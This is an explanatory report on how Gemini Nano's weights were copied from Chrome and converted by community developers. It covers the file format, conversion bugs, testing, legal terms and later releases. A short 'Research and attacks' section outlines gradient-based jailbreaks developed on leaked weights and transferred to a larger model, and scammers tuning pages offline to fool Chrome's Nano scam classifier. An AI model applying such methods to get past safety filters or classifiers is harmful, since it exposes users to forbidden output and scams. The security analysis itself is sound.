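Suppose a byte is B3 in hexadecimal, or 1011 0011 in binary. The lower half, 0011, is 3, and the upper half, 1011, is 11. Subtracting 8 from each gives −5 and 3, and multiplying by a scale factor of, say, 0.02 gives weights of −0.10 and 0.06. The weight in the lower half comes first, as it does in *quantized conversions*, a file of helper functions from the machine-learning library PyTorch.

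The arithmetic is the same as in Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, where a weight equals the scale times the difference between the stored integer and a "zero point". The converter uses a zero point of 8 for 4-bit weights and 0 for 8-bit weights, as Google's specification requires for the latter. Each byte holds a single 8-bit weight, so B3 is the integer −77 when read as one. The file probably mixes 4-bit and 8-bit weights, so the program has to check each tensor's type before it unpacks anything.

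Converting the file also requires matching scale factors to weights. Google's specification allows one factor for a whole tensor or one for each slice of it, such as a row. With one factor per row, the first 2,048 numbers in the gate matrix share the first factor, the next 2,048 share the second, and so on through 12,288 factors.

The person who posted Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewrite hadn't tested it, and it almost certainly fails at this step. It repeats each factor twice instead of 2,048 times, then multiplies a list of 25,165,824 numbers by a list of 24,576, which causes an error in PyTorch. The code could only work if the file had one factor for every two 4-bit weights. At four bytes per factor, the factors for the whole model would take up about 6.5 GB, more than three times the size of weights.bin.

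Renaming is simple text replacement. The new names follow the conventions of Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, which uses them for Gemma and many other model families:

| Part of the name in Chrome's file | Replacement |
|---|---|
| params.lm.transformer.x_layers_ | model.layers. |
| self_attention.q | self_attn.q_proj |
| self_attention.post | self_attn.o_proj |
| ff_layer.ffn_layer1_gate | mlp.gate_proj |
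| ff_layer.ffn_layer1 | mlp.up_proj |
| ff_layer.ffn_layer2 | mlp.down_proj |
| params.lm.softmax.logits_ffn | model.embed_tokens |

### The first attempts

ethanc8's original script saved each weight as a 32-bit number. It took more than two hours to dequantise the model and then ran out of memory while saving, so ethanc8 hadn't really tested the result. At four bytes each, 3.24 billion weights take up 12.97 GB. ethanc8 moved the job to GitHub Actions, a service that runs code on GitHub's servers, hoping that 16 GB of memory would be enough. That left about 3 GB for the original file, the operating system and whatever the saving step needed.

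BoscoTheDog also tried the script and got an error message saying that it needed a buffer of at least 1,802,465,126 bytes but had only 824. BoscoTheDog thought the computer was short of memory, but ethanc8 replied that the script must have opened an 824-byte file instead of the weights. The error message also shows that the script read the file's first four bytes as a position in the file and got 1,802,465,122, which is the letters "book" read as an integer. Alias files on Apple computers, which are shortcuts to other files, start with those letters, so BoscoTheDog had probably given the script a shortcut to weights.bin.

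QuietImpostor produced a complete file in about July 2024, possibly with ethanc8's script or a version of it. According to the model card for *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, the conversion took about 7 hours and 20 minutes and used about 26.56 GB of memory on a machine with 32 GB. That is roughly twice the size of the finished weights, so the program may have held all the tensors in memory along with a second copy for saving. If ethanc8's script did the same, 16 GB would not have been enough.

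Based on the run time, the script processed about 123,000 weights per second. An ordinary processor can do billions of multiplications per second, so the script was probably looping over the weights one at a time in Python, which is slow.

The conversion produced a 13 GB safetensors file. BoscoTheDog contributed tokenizer and settings files, which *Gemini Nano Safetensors* includes with the weights. QuietImpostor later found that a bug in the conversion code had saved every tensor as a flat list. The file contained all the numbers, probably in the right order, but didn't record where each row ended. A program written to load a 12,288 by 2,048 matrix will normally stop with an error if it gets a list of 25,165,824 numbers instead.

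Another user soon made a PyTorch version from this file. According to the card of *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*, it was meant for adapting the model to other software, including llama.cpp. lunahr's *gemini-nano-pytorch* appears to be the same conversion and is also 13 GB. The PyTorch file most likely has the flattened tensors too, because changing the format doesn't repair them. It is also slightly riskier to download than a safetensors file, because PyTorch's older files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens it, which safetensors can't do. Hugging Face's scan of lunahr's file found only three references to code, all ordinary ones for rebuilding tensors.

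### The version debugged with AI models

QuietImpostor released a second conversion around October 2024. On its card, QuietImpostor calls the original code "heavily bugged and extremely slow" and credits Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview with fixing it. QuietImpostor adds that the new file has many more two-dimensional tensors, which means the matrices had their rows and columns restored.

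QuietImpostor reported in BoscoTheDog's thread that dequantisation now took "at most a minute". That is several hundred times faster than before, although the new time, unlike the old one, excludes saving the file. The speed-up probably came from processing whole tensors at once. The code that Claude 3.5 Haiku later rewrote does this by applying a single operation to all the bytes of a matrix, which PyTorch runs in fast compiled code.

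Memory use hardly changed. QuietImpostor remembered it as around 27 GB, recommended a computer with 32 GB, and thought that the 30 GB on Kaggle, a site that lends out computing time, might be just enough. When another user asked whether the program could work on one tensor at a time, QuietImpostor agreed that it could and said they had gone with what was quickest. Haiku's rewrite, made in response to this question, dequantises the tensors one by one but keeps them all in memory until the end, so the computer still has to hold the entire converted model. A better program would write each tensor to disk and discard it from memory before starting on the next.

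The new file is 6.49 GB, half the size of the July one, because it stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. QuietImpostor added the conversion script to the repository about a month after the weights, so other people could convert their own copies of Chrome's file.

### Relabelling Nano as Gemma

Neither safetensors release came with code to run the model. In the Hugging Face discussion *how to quantize to GGUF quantization*, one user suggested that QuietImpostor's first release might make a GGUF version possible. Another doubted it, "as we don't have the source code to Gemini". A third asked what was stopping them from writing the code themselves and was told it would be very hard.

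The second release had the same problem. In *QuietImpostor/Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, Johntaber asked mradermacher, who quantises models for other people, to process it, and suggested that it "might be the best small model". mradermacher agreed to try, but the model's settings file didn't name an architecture, so neither Transformers nor llama.cpp could identify the model type. mradermacher closed the request after learning that the architecture was missing because the code to run the model didn't exist yet.

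QuietImpostor had already tried a way around this in about August 2024, on the idea that the existing Gemma code might run Nano if the two models were similar enough. QuietImpostor's *Gemini-Nano-Gemmafied* contains a short script, gemmafy_gemini.py, and a version of the model labelled "GemmaForCausalLM", the name of the Gemma code in Transformers. The label makes Transformers load the weights with that code, and the settings file sets the number of layers and their width, so the difference in depth between Nano and Gemma 2B is not an obstacle.

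The settings file also needs the number of attention heads, which can't be determined from the tensor shapes. The activation function and position encoding come from Gemma's code, but Nano may use different ones.

This version came out before QuietImpostor fixed the flattening bug, so the script presumably restored the shapes itself. Otherwise the Gemma code would have rejected the matrices.

Relabelling the model as Gemma also made it possible to convert it for llama.cpp, which supports that architecture. The same repository has a 6.49 GB GGUF file with 16-bit weights, the only GGUF version among these conversions. The file relies on all the assumptions made in the relabelling.

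### Why the relabelled file is 15.1 GB

The Gemmafied safetensors file is 15.1 GB, about 2 GB more than the release it came from. QuietImpostor didn't explain the difference, but it is consistent with the script saving the embedding matrix twice. The matrix has 524,550,144 weights, which take up 2.10 GB at four bytes each. Adding that to the original release's 12.97 GB gives 15.07 GB.

A conversion script could easily save a second copy by mistake. Some models use separate matrices to look up incoming tokens and to score possible next ones. Gemma uses the same matrix for both, according to NVIDIA's page on *Gemma*, and Nano seems to do so too. A script that fills both places with that matrix and saves them separately would produce a file of exactly this size.

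The GGUF file's size supports this explanation. With one embedding, the 16-bit weights take up 6.48 GB, and the tokenizer adds a few megabytes. With two, the file would have been about 7.5 GB. The duplicate therefore seems to have been dropped in the conversion to GGUF, as expected if the two copies were identical. This is an inference from file sizes and could be checked by listing the tensors in the 15.1 GB file. A later file by QuietImpostor, in *Gemini-Nano-Gemmafied-V2*, is the same size, so it probably has the same duplicate.

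| File | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| wave-on-discord's copy of Chrome's weights.bin | 4, some 8 | 1.78 GB |
| *Gemini Nano Safetensors* | 32 | 13 GB |
| lunahr's PyTorch version | 32 | 13 GB |
| Gemmafied, safetensors | 32 (inferred) | 15.1 GB |
| Gemmafied, GGUF | 16 | 6.49 GB |
| *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2* | 16 | 6.49 GB |

### Why a larger file is no better

The 13 GB file is more than seven times the size of the original but contains no more information about the model. In a row of 4-bit weights that share a scale factor of 0.02, every weight is one of sixteen values, from −0.16 to 0.14 in steps of 0.02. Dequantisation stores each weight in 32 bits, but the weights in that row still take only those sixteen values.

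The 16-bit release is slightly less exact than the 32-bit one. It uses bfloat16, which covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with far fewer digits, and rounding to it can change a weight by up to 0.4%. For a 4-bit weight, that is at most about a thirtieth of the gap between neighbouring values, while Google's quantisation could already have moved the weight by half a gap. The gaps in an 8-bit matrix are much narrower, so rounding its largest weights can introduce about as much error as quantisation.

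Larger files are also slower to run. Making the model small again would mean quantising it a second time, which Johntaber had asked for. Unless the new scheme uses the same scale factors for the same groups of weights, it rounds numbers that Google has already rounded, and the errors add up.

The conversions were useful because ordinary tools could open the resulting files. A researcher can load a safetensors file in a few lines of Python and look at any matrix in it.

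### How to test a conversion

A model loader normally checks each tensor's name and shape. This catches flattened matrices but misses any mistake that leaves names and shapes unchanged.

The step that subtracts 8 could introduce such a mistake. It is correct only if Google added 8 to each 4-bit number before storing it. Many programs instead store negative numbers in two's complement, where a stored 3 means 3 and a stored 11 means −5. Read that way, the byte B3 gives 0.06 and −0.10, the same two weights in the opposite order. A stored 0 would mean 0, but the converter would read it as −8, turning some of the model's smallest weights into its largest in magnitude. The converted file would have the same size and shapes either way.

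Square matrices are another risk because their shape doesn't change if a converter swaps their rows and columns. Nano has 64 matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, which are the query and attention output matrices in its 32 layers. In *Razor weights*, a set of converted models from 2026, godofecht describes the result of this mistake in another model as "fluent nonsense rather than an error". The scale factors have a similar problem, since 2,048 factors could belong to either the rows or the columns of a square matrix.

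Relabelling can also introduce errors. Gemma's normalisation step multiplies by one plus the stored weight, as Forgather's *Gemma-3 (text)* explains for a later model in the family. If Nano's file stores the full multiplier, the Gemma code would add one to it at every normalisation step, turning a multiplier of 1.1 into 2.1.

A converted model can load and produce text but still not work correctly. In *AI edge torch api converted Gemma 2b inference via Mediapipe on Android*, developers describe converting Gemma 2B to TFLite and running it on a phone, where it produced garbled characters. The same file gave normal output on their server, so they suspected MediaPipe's handling of such files.

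The standard test of a conversion is to compare the converted model's outputs with the original's. *Legacy model contribution*, Hugging Face's guide for developers who add models to Transformers, says to give both models the same token numbers and check that their outputs agree to within 0.001. If they don't, the developer compares the models stage by stage, starting with the embeddings, to find where the numbers first diverge, which is usually where the bug is. Common causes listed in the guide include a missing activation function, wrong position encoding and an embedding matrix that should be shared between the model's input and output but isn't. The developer should also print any weights that the new code didn't use. Transformers starts with random numbers and replaces them with the stored weights, so a misnamed tensor can leave random numbers in the model.

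Half of this test was possible from the start, because anyone could run the original Nano file in MediaPipe by following the instructions in *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. MediaPipe's simple web example returns text without token scores, so the easiest version of the test would be to set top-K to 1 in both programs and compare their answers to the same prompts. With that setting, each program always picks the highest-scoring token. Both would also have to add the same markers to the prompt. Small rounding differences can change which token is picked when two scores are close, so answers that diverge after several sentences would be less worrying than answers that differ from the first word.

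godofecht's figures are an example of what a published test looks like. For an 8-bit version of Gemma 3 1B, the highest-scoring token matched the reference model's on all five test prompts, and the scores of the reference's top 50 tokens had a correlation of 0.950 with the converted model's. Some layers of that model only look back 512 tokens, so godofecht also tested prompts of 354 and 1,064 tokens, because a mistake in that limit wouldn't show up on short ones.

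Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for any of the Nano conversions. The cards of the two safetensors releases and the PyTorch version don't include one, and without code to run the converted weights, their makers had no output to compare with MediaPipe's. The Gemmafied version had code that could load it, but Transformers seems to have generated its card automatically during the upload.

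## What the copied model could and could not be used for

People who only wanted to try the copied model didn't need any of the conversions. They could put the sample web page and script from *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* in the same folder as weights.bin, start a web server on their own computer with one command, and open the page in a browser. This method doesn't use Chrome's Prompt API. The instructions are to open the page in Chrome, but BoscoTheDog linked to a Reddit post about running Nano in Brave, another browser based on Chromium.

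### Why MediaPipe could run the file

*Unlocking 7B+ language models in your browser* (Mullen, 2024) explains how Google's MediaPipe toolkit runs a language model in a web page. Google compiles the toolkit's code to WebAssembly, a low-level format that all major browsers can run. The page reads the model file in pieces and copies them to the graphics processor, which does all the model's calculations. Before reaching the graphics processor, the data passes through JavaScript, where many basic data types can't hold more than about 2 GB, and through WebAssembly's memory, which is limited to about 4.3 GB. Chrome's 1.78 GB file was below both limits.

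Mullen says the software had to be a single library that could adapt to many models and read the single-file TFLite format, which Google uses in many products. Nano was already in that format, but developers had to convert other companies' models to it first.

The runtime also needed code for Nano's architecture, and Google probably built that code into MediaPipe because its own products used the same engine. Chen and Iyengar (2025) say in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* that one engine runs Nano in Chrome and open models in MediaPipe. They wrote this a year after the first copies, but two other findings also suggest shared code. An engineer at the browser company Island found references to both LiteRT and MediaPipe in Chrome's closed code for running the model (*Looking Inside Chromium’s On-Device AI Stack*, 2026). DEJAN's *There’s a small army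 of on-device models coming to Chrome* lists GEMINI_XS, the label on the first safetensors release, alongside Gemma and StableLM model types.

Google never promised that Nano would run in MediaPipe, since it wasn't among the supported models. A later release could have stopped running it without breaking any documented feature.

Tests in Chrome are the best available guide to the quality of the copy's output, since the weights are probably the same. Browsertech Digest found the results "hit-or-miss" in June 2024. With the temperature at 0, the model was fairly good at writing JavaScript for simple tasks, such as finding the square root of 188, and at returning lists of cities or Shakespeare plays in JSON, a structured data format. It also made some things up. More often, it stopped before finishing, which left code or data that a program couldn't read.

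### Other runtimes

llama.cpp and Transformers have separate code for each architecture they support, and neither had any for Gemini. Adding an architecture name to the settings file that mradermacher called "suspiciously empty", when declining the request from Johntaber, would therefore not have been enough.

Writing that code would have been difficult but probably possible. Much of it could have come from Gemma, and a developer could have tested guesses about the rest against the original file running in MediaPipe. Nobody seems to have published a working version. In November 2024 a user opened a discussion titled "Error when running" on the page for *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, a release that included no code for running the model.

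The developer who answered BoscoTheDog's question about Transformers.js said that running Nano without MediaPipe was a goal. The code in the repository where BoscoTheDog had asked then only called the browser's built-in model, if it had one, so it couldn't run the copy elsewhere.

The Gemmafied versions at least had an architecture that both programs recognised. QuietImpostor published the files without sample output, and there seem to be no reports from people who ran them. About two months after the first Gemmafied release, QuietImpostor was still only hoping to get the weights working as a Gemma 2 model, which suggests that the Gemmafied versions didn't work properly. That is only an inference, but there is no evidence that any of them ever produced coherent text.

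### Base model or instruction-tuned model

A base model continues whatever text it receives. It might follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because both are common in its training data. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses. wave-on-discord first thought Chrome's model was a base model but later changed their mind.

The later view is more likely to be right. Browsertech Digest got code and JSON just by asking for them, and the model put its code in formatted blocks even when asked for code alone. Chat models often learn to do this in training. Baheux and colleagues also advised developers to give the model a persona and rules, such as to respond in a friendly tone, which suggests it could follow instructions. Some of their other examples would suit a base model, though. One prompt contains an article and ends with "A paraphrased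 summary of this article is:", leaving the model to complete the sentence.

A missing turn marker could explain the confusion. Chrome added a marker called ctrl23 to each prompt, but MediaPipe's sample page sends only what the user types. Without the marker, even a tuned model may treat a question as unfinished and continue it. This may be what wave-on-discord saw at first, although their card doesn't include the prompts they tried.

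According to Baheux and colleagues, the marker consists of ordinary characters that a developer can type. They recommend putting it after every example in a prompt with several, to show where each one ends. Someone using the copy could do the same if MediaPipe's tokenizer recognises the characters as a marker and doesn't split them up like ordinary text. They could test this by sending the same questions with and without the marker.

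The copy also didn't manage conversations as Chrome did. From version 128.0.6606.0, Chrome kept earlier messages in a session, while the sample page sent only the current contents of the text box. To hold a conversation, the user would have to include the earlier messages each time or write code to do so.

### The adapter

The adapter that wave-on-discord uploaded was probably made for one of Chrome's own features. The repository contains 119 MB of adapter weights, a configuration file and an empty file called model.tflite. Island's engineer also found an empty model.tflite in the package for Chrome's summarising feature, along with a configuration file containing prompt templates. This suggests that the empty file was not an upload error and that the adapter came from the system that supplies Chrome's features with their settings.

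Its size is about right for a LoRA adapter covering the whole model. With an inner dimension of 32, such an adapter would have a pair of thin matrices for each of the seven matrices in each of Nano's 32 layers. That would total 57.1 million weights, or 114 MB at 16 bits. An adapter with an inner dimension of 16, stored at 32 bits, would be the same size.

It is less clear which feature the adapter was for. 9to5Google's *Gemini Nano is coming to Chrome, starting with ‘Help Me Write’* reported that Nano's first use in the desktop browser would be a writing assistant, starting with Chrome 126. That fits the date of the upload, but no one has confirmed the connection. In BoscoTheDog's thread, ethanc8 wondered whether the adapter prevented the model from generating images, and whether running the model without it might restore that ability. A writing feature is a simpler explanation and better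 supported by the files.

The adapter's configuration file might answer the question. It is long enough to hold a few paragraphs of instructions, and Chromium publishes the definition needed to decode such files. Island's engineer used that definition to decode the summariser's file and found an instruction describing the model as "a skilled assistant".

People who wanted to use Nano for general text didn't need the adapter. Chrome didn't always need one either. Chromium's *Change model adaptation requirement as optional* changed the browser so that a missing adapter alone no longer caused a failure.

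### Images and audio

Google designed the Gemini family to handle images and sound as well as text, but the copied model could handle only text. An encoder turns a picture or recording into lists of numbers that the language model can process like tokens. Chen and Iyengar describe the image and audio encoders as separate parts that the engine loads only when a task needs them, and wave-on-discord's upload has no encoder files.

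The weights file doesn't seem to contain an encoder either. Its 32 text layers and embedding account for the 3.24 billion weights in the conversions, leaving room for at most a few million more. Image and speech encoders usually have tens or hundreds of millions. Some Nano variants on DEJAN's list have "USM_700M" in their names. USM is Google's speech model, so these variants probably had a speech part with about 700 million weights.

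ethanc8 asked what it would take to restore the missing abilities. The best option would be to obtain the encoders Google had trained to work with Nano, but they were not in the copied files. A developer could train a new encoder instead, which would be a research project in its own right and would need working model code.

### Chrome's safety checks

Chrome can use a separate model to check text for safety. Chromium's *text safety model metadata.proto* (2023) defines the settings for this check. The safety model scores a text in several categories, such as toxicity or sexual content, and Chrome filters the text if any score reaches the threshold for the feature in use. Google can also restrict the check to certain languages. A later version of the file also allows the check to cover the user's request.

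Each feature's configuration contains further controls. Chromium's *on device model execution config.proto* (2024) has fields for prompt templates, rules for removing parts of the output, and a fallback safety check on a server. None of these are in the weights, so someone who runs weights.bin in MediaPipe gets the model's output without them.

It isn't clear how much of this applied to the Prompt API in June 2024. Chromium's *Allow text safety requirement to be configurable per feature* let Google decide for each feature whether the check was required. Baheux and colleagues list "The response was disabled" among the errors developers might see, but they don't give the cause. It could mean a filter had blocked the output.

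A copy keeps any caution that Google trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Like most open-weight models, it comes without a separate filter, and developers who build products with such models have to add their own.

### Fine-tuning and commercial use

MediaPipe can run a model but can't train one. Training requires code that works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and developers usually write the model in PyTorch to get this. Without the model code, people could not fine-tune the copied model or use it in Transformers. They also could not train only an adapter, which takes less computation, because the training program still has to run the base model.

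Hugging Face lists two "finetunes" of wave-on-discord's copy, but this doesn't mean that anyone trained it further. The site relies on what uploaders report about a model's origin. It also labels QuietImpostor's second conversion as fine-tuned, although QuietImpostor describes only a change of format.

Google had the code needed for fine-tuning, and its work shows what fine-tuning could do. Google's *Enhancing Gemini Nano* describes training a LoRA adapter to improve summaries of every style and length, then checking the results for factual accuracy, coverage, format and readability.

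The copy was of little use to a business, even leaving aside the missing licence. Every visitor to a website that used it would have had to download 1.78 GB, and the business would have had no documentation, updates or support. A company that wanted a local model in its product could avoid most of these problems by choosing an open-weight one.

Competitors could learn something from the files, but the most useful parts were often not the weights. DEJAN, a search-marketing firm, learned how Chrome's scam detection identifies the brand behind a web page from the prompt in a configuration file. Although DEJAN already had Nano's weights, it used Gemma to reproduce the feature, because it considered Gemma about as capable and an open model was more convenient.

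### Research and attacks

No published research seems to have used the copied weights. Researchers could have studied Nano's internal workings or measured how closely its embedding matches Gemma's, which has the same shape. That comparison needs only the safetensors file, since it doesn't involve running the model. For most other questions, Gemma was a better choice because Google had published its code and training methods, and other researchers could repeat the work.

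Security researchers were interested in the weights because an attacker who has them, along with working code, can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, and repeat this until the model produces that answer. Attacks developed this way on open models have sometimes worked on chatbots whose weights were secret. Since Nano was trained to imitate a larger Gemini model, an attack developed on Nano might have been more likely to work on that larger model than one developed on an unrelated model.

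That is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. The larger models also had their own safety training and filters, and attackers could legally study Gemma, another close relative, with much less effort. Without working model code, an attacker with the copied file could only try prompts and look at the answers. Chrome's users could already do that through an internal browser page that, as Island's engineer explains, lets them send prompts directly to the model.

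Attacks on Chrome's own features are a more practical concern. According to DEJAN, Chrome gives Nano the text of a suspicious page, prompts it for the brand and the page's purpose, and passes the answers to another classifier. A scammer with a copy of the right model version could rewrite a page offline until Nano's output described it as harmless. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* already assumes that anyone who controls any of a model's input can control all of its output. An extracted copy makes such an attack easier to test, though again the scammer could use an ordinary installation of Chrome.

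### Why Nano doesn't reveal the larger model

Google made Nano by distillation, so it might seem that the larger model's secrets could be recovered from it. In the usual form of distillation, the larger model (the teacher) reads a piece of text and gives every possible next token a probability pᵢ. The smaller model (the student) gives its own probabilities qᵢ for the same tokens. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

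−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

The teacher's weights don't appear in this formula and affect the student only through the probabilities. Many different networks could produce the same probabilities, so nobody can work out the teacher's number of layers, matrix sizes or weights from the student. Nano's weights are a separate solution to the same prediction problem, in a network with its own architecture.

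The file is also far too small to contain the teacher. Google hasn't published the sizes of the larger Gemini models, but a model with 100 billion weights, for example, would take up 200 GB at 16 bits per weight, over a hundred times the size of Chrome's file.

Nano can still reveal something about the teacher's behaviour, since it may have picked up the teacher's style, refusals and some of its mistakes. The two models probably share a vocabulary, because this kind of training compares their probabilities token by token. By June 2024, however, Google had already released much of Gemini's vocabulary with Gemma.

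### Compared with open-weight models

In June 2024 Nano looked fairly good for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Google had reported 56% for Nano-2 and 42% for the first Gemma 2B. But Microsoft had released Phi-3-mini two months before the first known copy of Nano, and two more strong competitors came out within about three months after it. The scores below are the developers' own, measured under somewhat different test conditions. Nano's score is for the version in Google's 2023 report, which may differ from the one in Chrome.

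| Model | Weights published | Size | Maximum context | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-2 | Never officially | 3.25 billion | 32,000 tokens | 56% |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 128,000 tokens | 69% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 2.6 billion | 8,000 tokens | 51–52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | 3.2 billion | 128,000 tokens | 63% |

The copy of Nano was mainly useful to people who were curious about Nano. Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 3B scored higher than Nano and could handle longer texts. Gemma 2 2B scored slightly lower, but it is smaller, and Google supported it in MediaPipe. All three ran in Transformers and llama.cpp, and developers could fine-tune them with standard tools.

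By 2026 the gap was much wider. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) announced open models with a 128,000-token context, support for over 140 languages, and image and audio processing. The smallest, E2B, needs less than 1.5 GB of memory on some devices, less than the size of the 2024 weights file. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, it generates 7.6 tokens, or roughly five English words, per second. Developers can try it from the command line without writing any code.

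## Google's terms and its later distribution choices

The only rules the uploaders of Gemini Nano mentioned were in Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which concerns what people do with a model. The ban on copying was in the more general Google Terms of Service. Google (2024) put a new version of these terms into force on 22 May 2024, 25 days before the first known copy appeared on Hugging Face.

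### The rules in force in June 2024

People accept Google's Terms of Service by using a Google service, whether or not they are signed in. Google gives each user a free licence to use any software that comes with the service. The licence applies only to that user, who may not "copy, modify, distribute, sell, or lease any part" of Google's services or software. A separate clause bans reverse engineering Google's technology, including its machine learning models, to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information, except where the law allows it.

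Posting weights.bin on Hugging Face almost certainly broke the ban on copying and distributing. Even if a file of numbers doesn't count as software, this one seems clearly to be part of a Google service, because Chrome downloads it as a component and its AI features don't work without it. The open-source licences that cover most of Chrome's code don't permit the upload either. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), the Chrome team's request to release the Prompt API to all websites, lists the language model as something the feature needs from outside the open-source code.

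The reverse-engineering clause is harder to apply. Copying a file isn't reverse engineering, but working out its number formats and scale factors, as the makers of the safetensors versions did, comes closer. Even that would break the clause only if the weights count as proprietary information, and the makers could argue that they don't because Google itself distributed them.

Chrome also has its own additional terms. The version Google (2025) published in January 2025 begins with a statement that anyone who uses Chrome agrees to the general Terms of Service, and Google kept that statement in September. The mid-2024 version very probably had it too.

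Google's separate terms for generative AI had just lapsed. According to a notice on the *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), they stopped applying on 22 May 2024, except to business partners whose signed agreements refer to them. Until then, they had banned people from using the services to develop machine learning models. Google's new general terms have a narrower rule against using AI-generated content from its services for that purpose. That rule would cover a developer who trained a model on Nano's answers, but not one who only converted its weights.

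The uploaders linked to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), which prohibits activities such as crime, spam, harassment, deception and making pornography, but has no rule about copying or reverse engineering. Its closest rule bans attempts to get around safety filters. Someone who runs the weights in MediaPipe does so without Chrome's filters, but the policy applies to people using Google services that refer to it, and a copied file on a person's own web page is arguably no longer a Google service.

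| Document | In force in June 2024? | Limits on use | Copying and reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Terms of Service (May 2024) | Yes | Several, including fraud and jailbreaking | Bans copying, and reverse engineering for proprietary information |
| Chrome's additional terms | Yes | Refer to the general terms | Refer to the general terms |
| Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (March 2023) | Yes | Its whole content | No rule |
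| Generative AI Additional Terms (August 2023) | No | No developing of machine learning models | No rule |

The general terms vary by country. French users, for example, have a contract with Google Ireland, but their terms contain the same clauses on copying and reverse engineering (Google, 2024).

9to5Google (2024) published the wording on reverse engineering on 16 April, a month before Google announced the Chrome preview, so the terms were not a reaction to the Chrome copies. In a summary of the changes for European users, Google (2024) said it added the new section on abuse because a small number of people had not been respecting its rules, but it gave no examples.

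### What the law could add

Google's terms bind only people who accepted them. Most people who download Nano from Hugging Face have probably accepted them by using some other Google product. Google would have to rely on copyright or trade secret law to act against anyone who hadn't.

No court seems to have decided whether model weights can be copyrighted. US copyright law protects only works with at least a little human creativity, regardless of the money or effort spent on them. Google's staff made many choices about Nano's training data and design, but a program then set its 3.24 billion weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce an error. Google could compare this to photography, where the photographer's choices make the image protectable even though a machine records it. An opponent could reply that a photographer knows roughly what the picture will look like, while nobody could have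 predicted any of Nano's weights. Copyright also doesn't cover systems or methods of operation, and weights closely resemble a working part of a machine.

Copyright is much clearer for some of the other files that people copied. For example, the Windows library that dejanseo posted with the model is ordinary program code, so Google would have an easier case over it than over the weights.

A trade secret claim over the weights would be weak. Federal law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, provided that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but it allows others to discover that information through reverse engineering. Google sent weights.bin in readable form to anyone who switched on two settings. It could cite its terms as a precaution, but a judge might not find a contract alone reasonable. The data and methods that Google used to train Nano can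 still be trade secrets, since they aren't in the file.

Breach of contract would be the easiest claim to prove, though Google might not gain much from it. Google would have to show what it lost when people copied a model it gave away free. Federal copyright law can also override a contract that merely forbids copying. Google benefited from this in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), when a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a claim that Google had copied song lyrics from the website Genius in breach of the site's terms. A case about Nano might turn out differently because Google's terms specify California law and courts, where other precedents apply.

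### The 2025 clause on parameter weights

Google explicitly forbids extracting weights in its terms for another product, ML Kit. This is a toolkit for mobile app developers, and its GenAI API lets Android apps use the copy of Gemini Nano on a phone. Under the *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service*, dated 14 May 2025, developers may not try to "reverse engineer, extract, or replicate any component" of the service, such as "parameter weights". They also may not use the service to build models or products that compete with, for example, Nano.

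The clause accurately describes what had happened with Chrome eleven months earlier, but it governs Android developers who use ML Kit, and Google hasn't publicly connected it with the Chrome copies. Google's lawyers may have had those copies in mind. It seems at least as likely that they were writing standard protections for a new product, since the ban on competitors is in the same paragraph and has nothing to do with copied files. A clause aimed at people who copy the model from Chrome would also have been more useful in Chrome's terms.

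### Enforcement and surviving copies

A Hugging Face user argued in *how to quantize to GGUF quantization* that the uploaded model couldn't be real, because the site's staff would have deleted a real one "in less than 30 mins". The user claimed to have heard this from a staff member.

The prediction was wrong by about two years. One re-upload, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, was still on the site in July 2026 and still had its disclaimer of ownership. SanFengLee had posted another extraction in January 2026. Neither uploader had tried to hide where the files came from, and anyone at Google could have found them with a simple search.

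Google may have had other copies removed, or sent notices that Hugging Face rejected. Doubts about copyright wouldn't necessarily have stopped Google from trying, because websites usually take a file down after a formal copyright notice without waiting for a court. In 2023, Meta used such a notice to remove a GitHub project that helped people download the leaked weights of its LLaMA models. But Google clearly hadn't made a thorough effort to clear Nano from Hugging Face.

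Google has not given a reason for leaving these copies up. It could still act. Under its terms, it doesn't give up any rights by delaying, and it can suspend the accounts of people who break the rules materially or repeatedly. The most likely explanation is that removing the copies wasn't worth the effort. By late 2024, better open models were available, and Chrome was sending the latest Nano to more and more computers anyway.

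### From preview to general release

In April 2025 Denicola (2025), in *Intent to Prototype*, announced work on a version of the Prompt API for ordinary websites. Browser extensions already had access through a trial. The new version would accept images and sound as well as text. The release took another year:

| Date | Chrome version | Who could use the Prompt API |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 128 (pre-release) | Developers, on their own computers |
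| June 2025 | 138 | All extensions |
| August 2025 | 139 | Websites that had registered for a trial |
| May 2026 | 148 | All websites |

From version 138, people who used these extensions or websites no longer had to turn on any flags. Google also relaxed the hardware requirements, which many ordinary laptops now meet. The 2024 preview needed a graphics processor with at least 4 GB of memory, but according to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), a computer without one can run the model on its main processor if it has four cores and 16 GB of memory.

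Chrome switched from Gemini Nano 2 to Nano 3 during the website trial, as Reilly Grant of the Chrome team mentioned in reply to Bogadi. Shopifreaks' *Google ships Chrome Prompt API embedding Gemini Nano despite formal opposition* gives the model's size at the general release as 4.27 GB, about 2.4 times that of the June 2024 file. The file's name and location hadn't changed.

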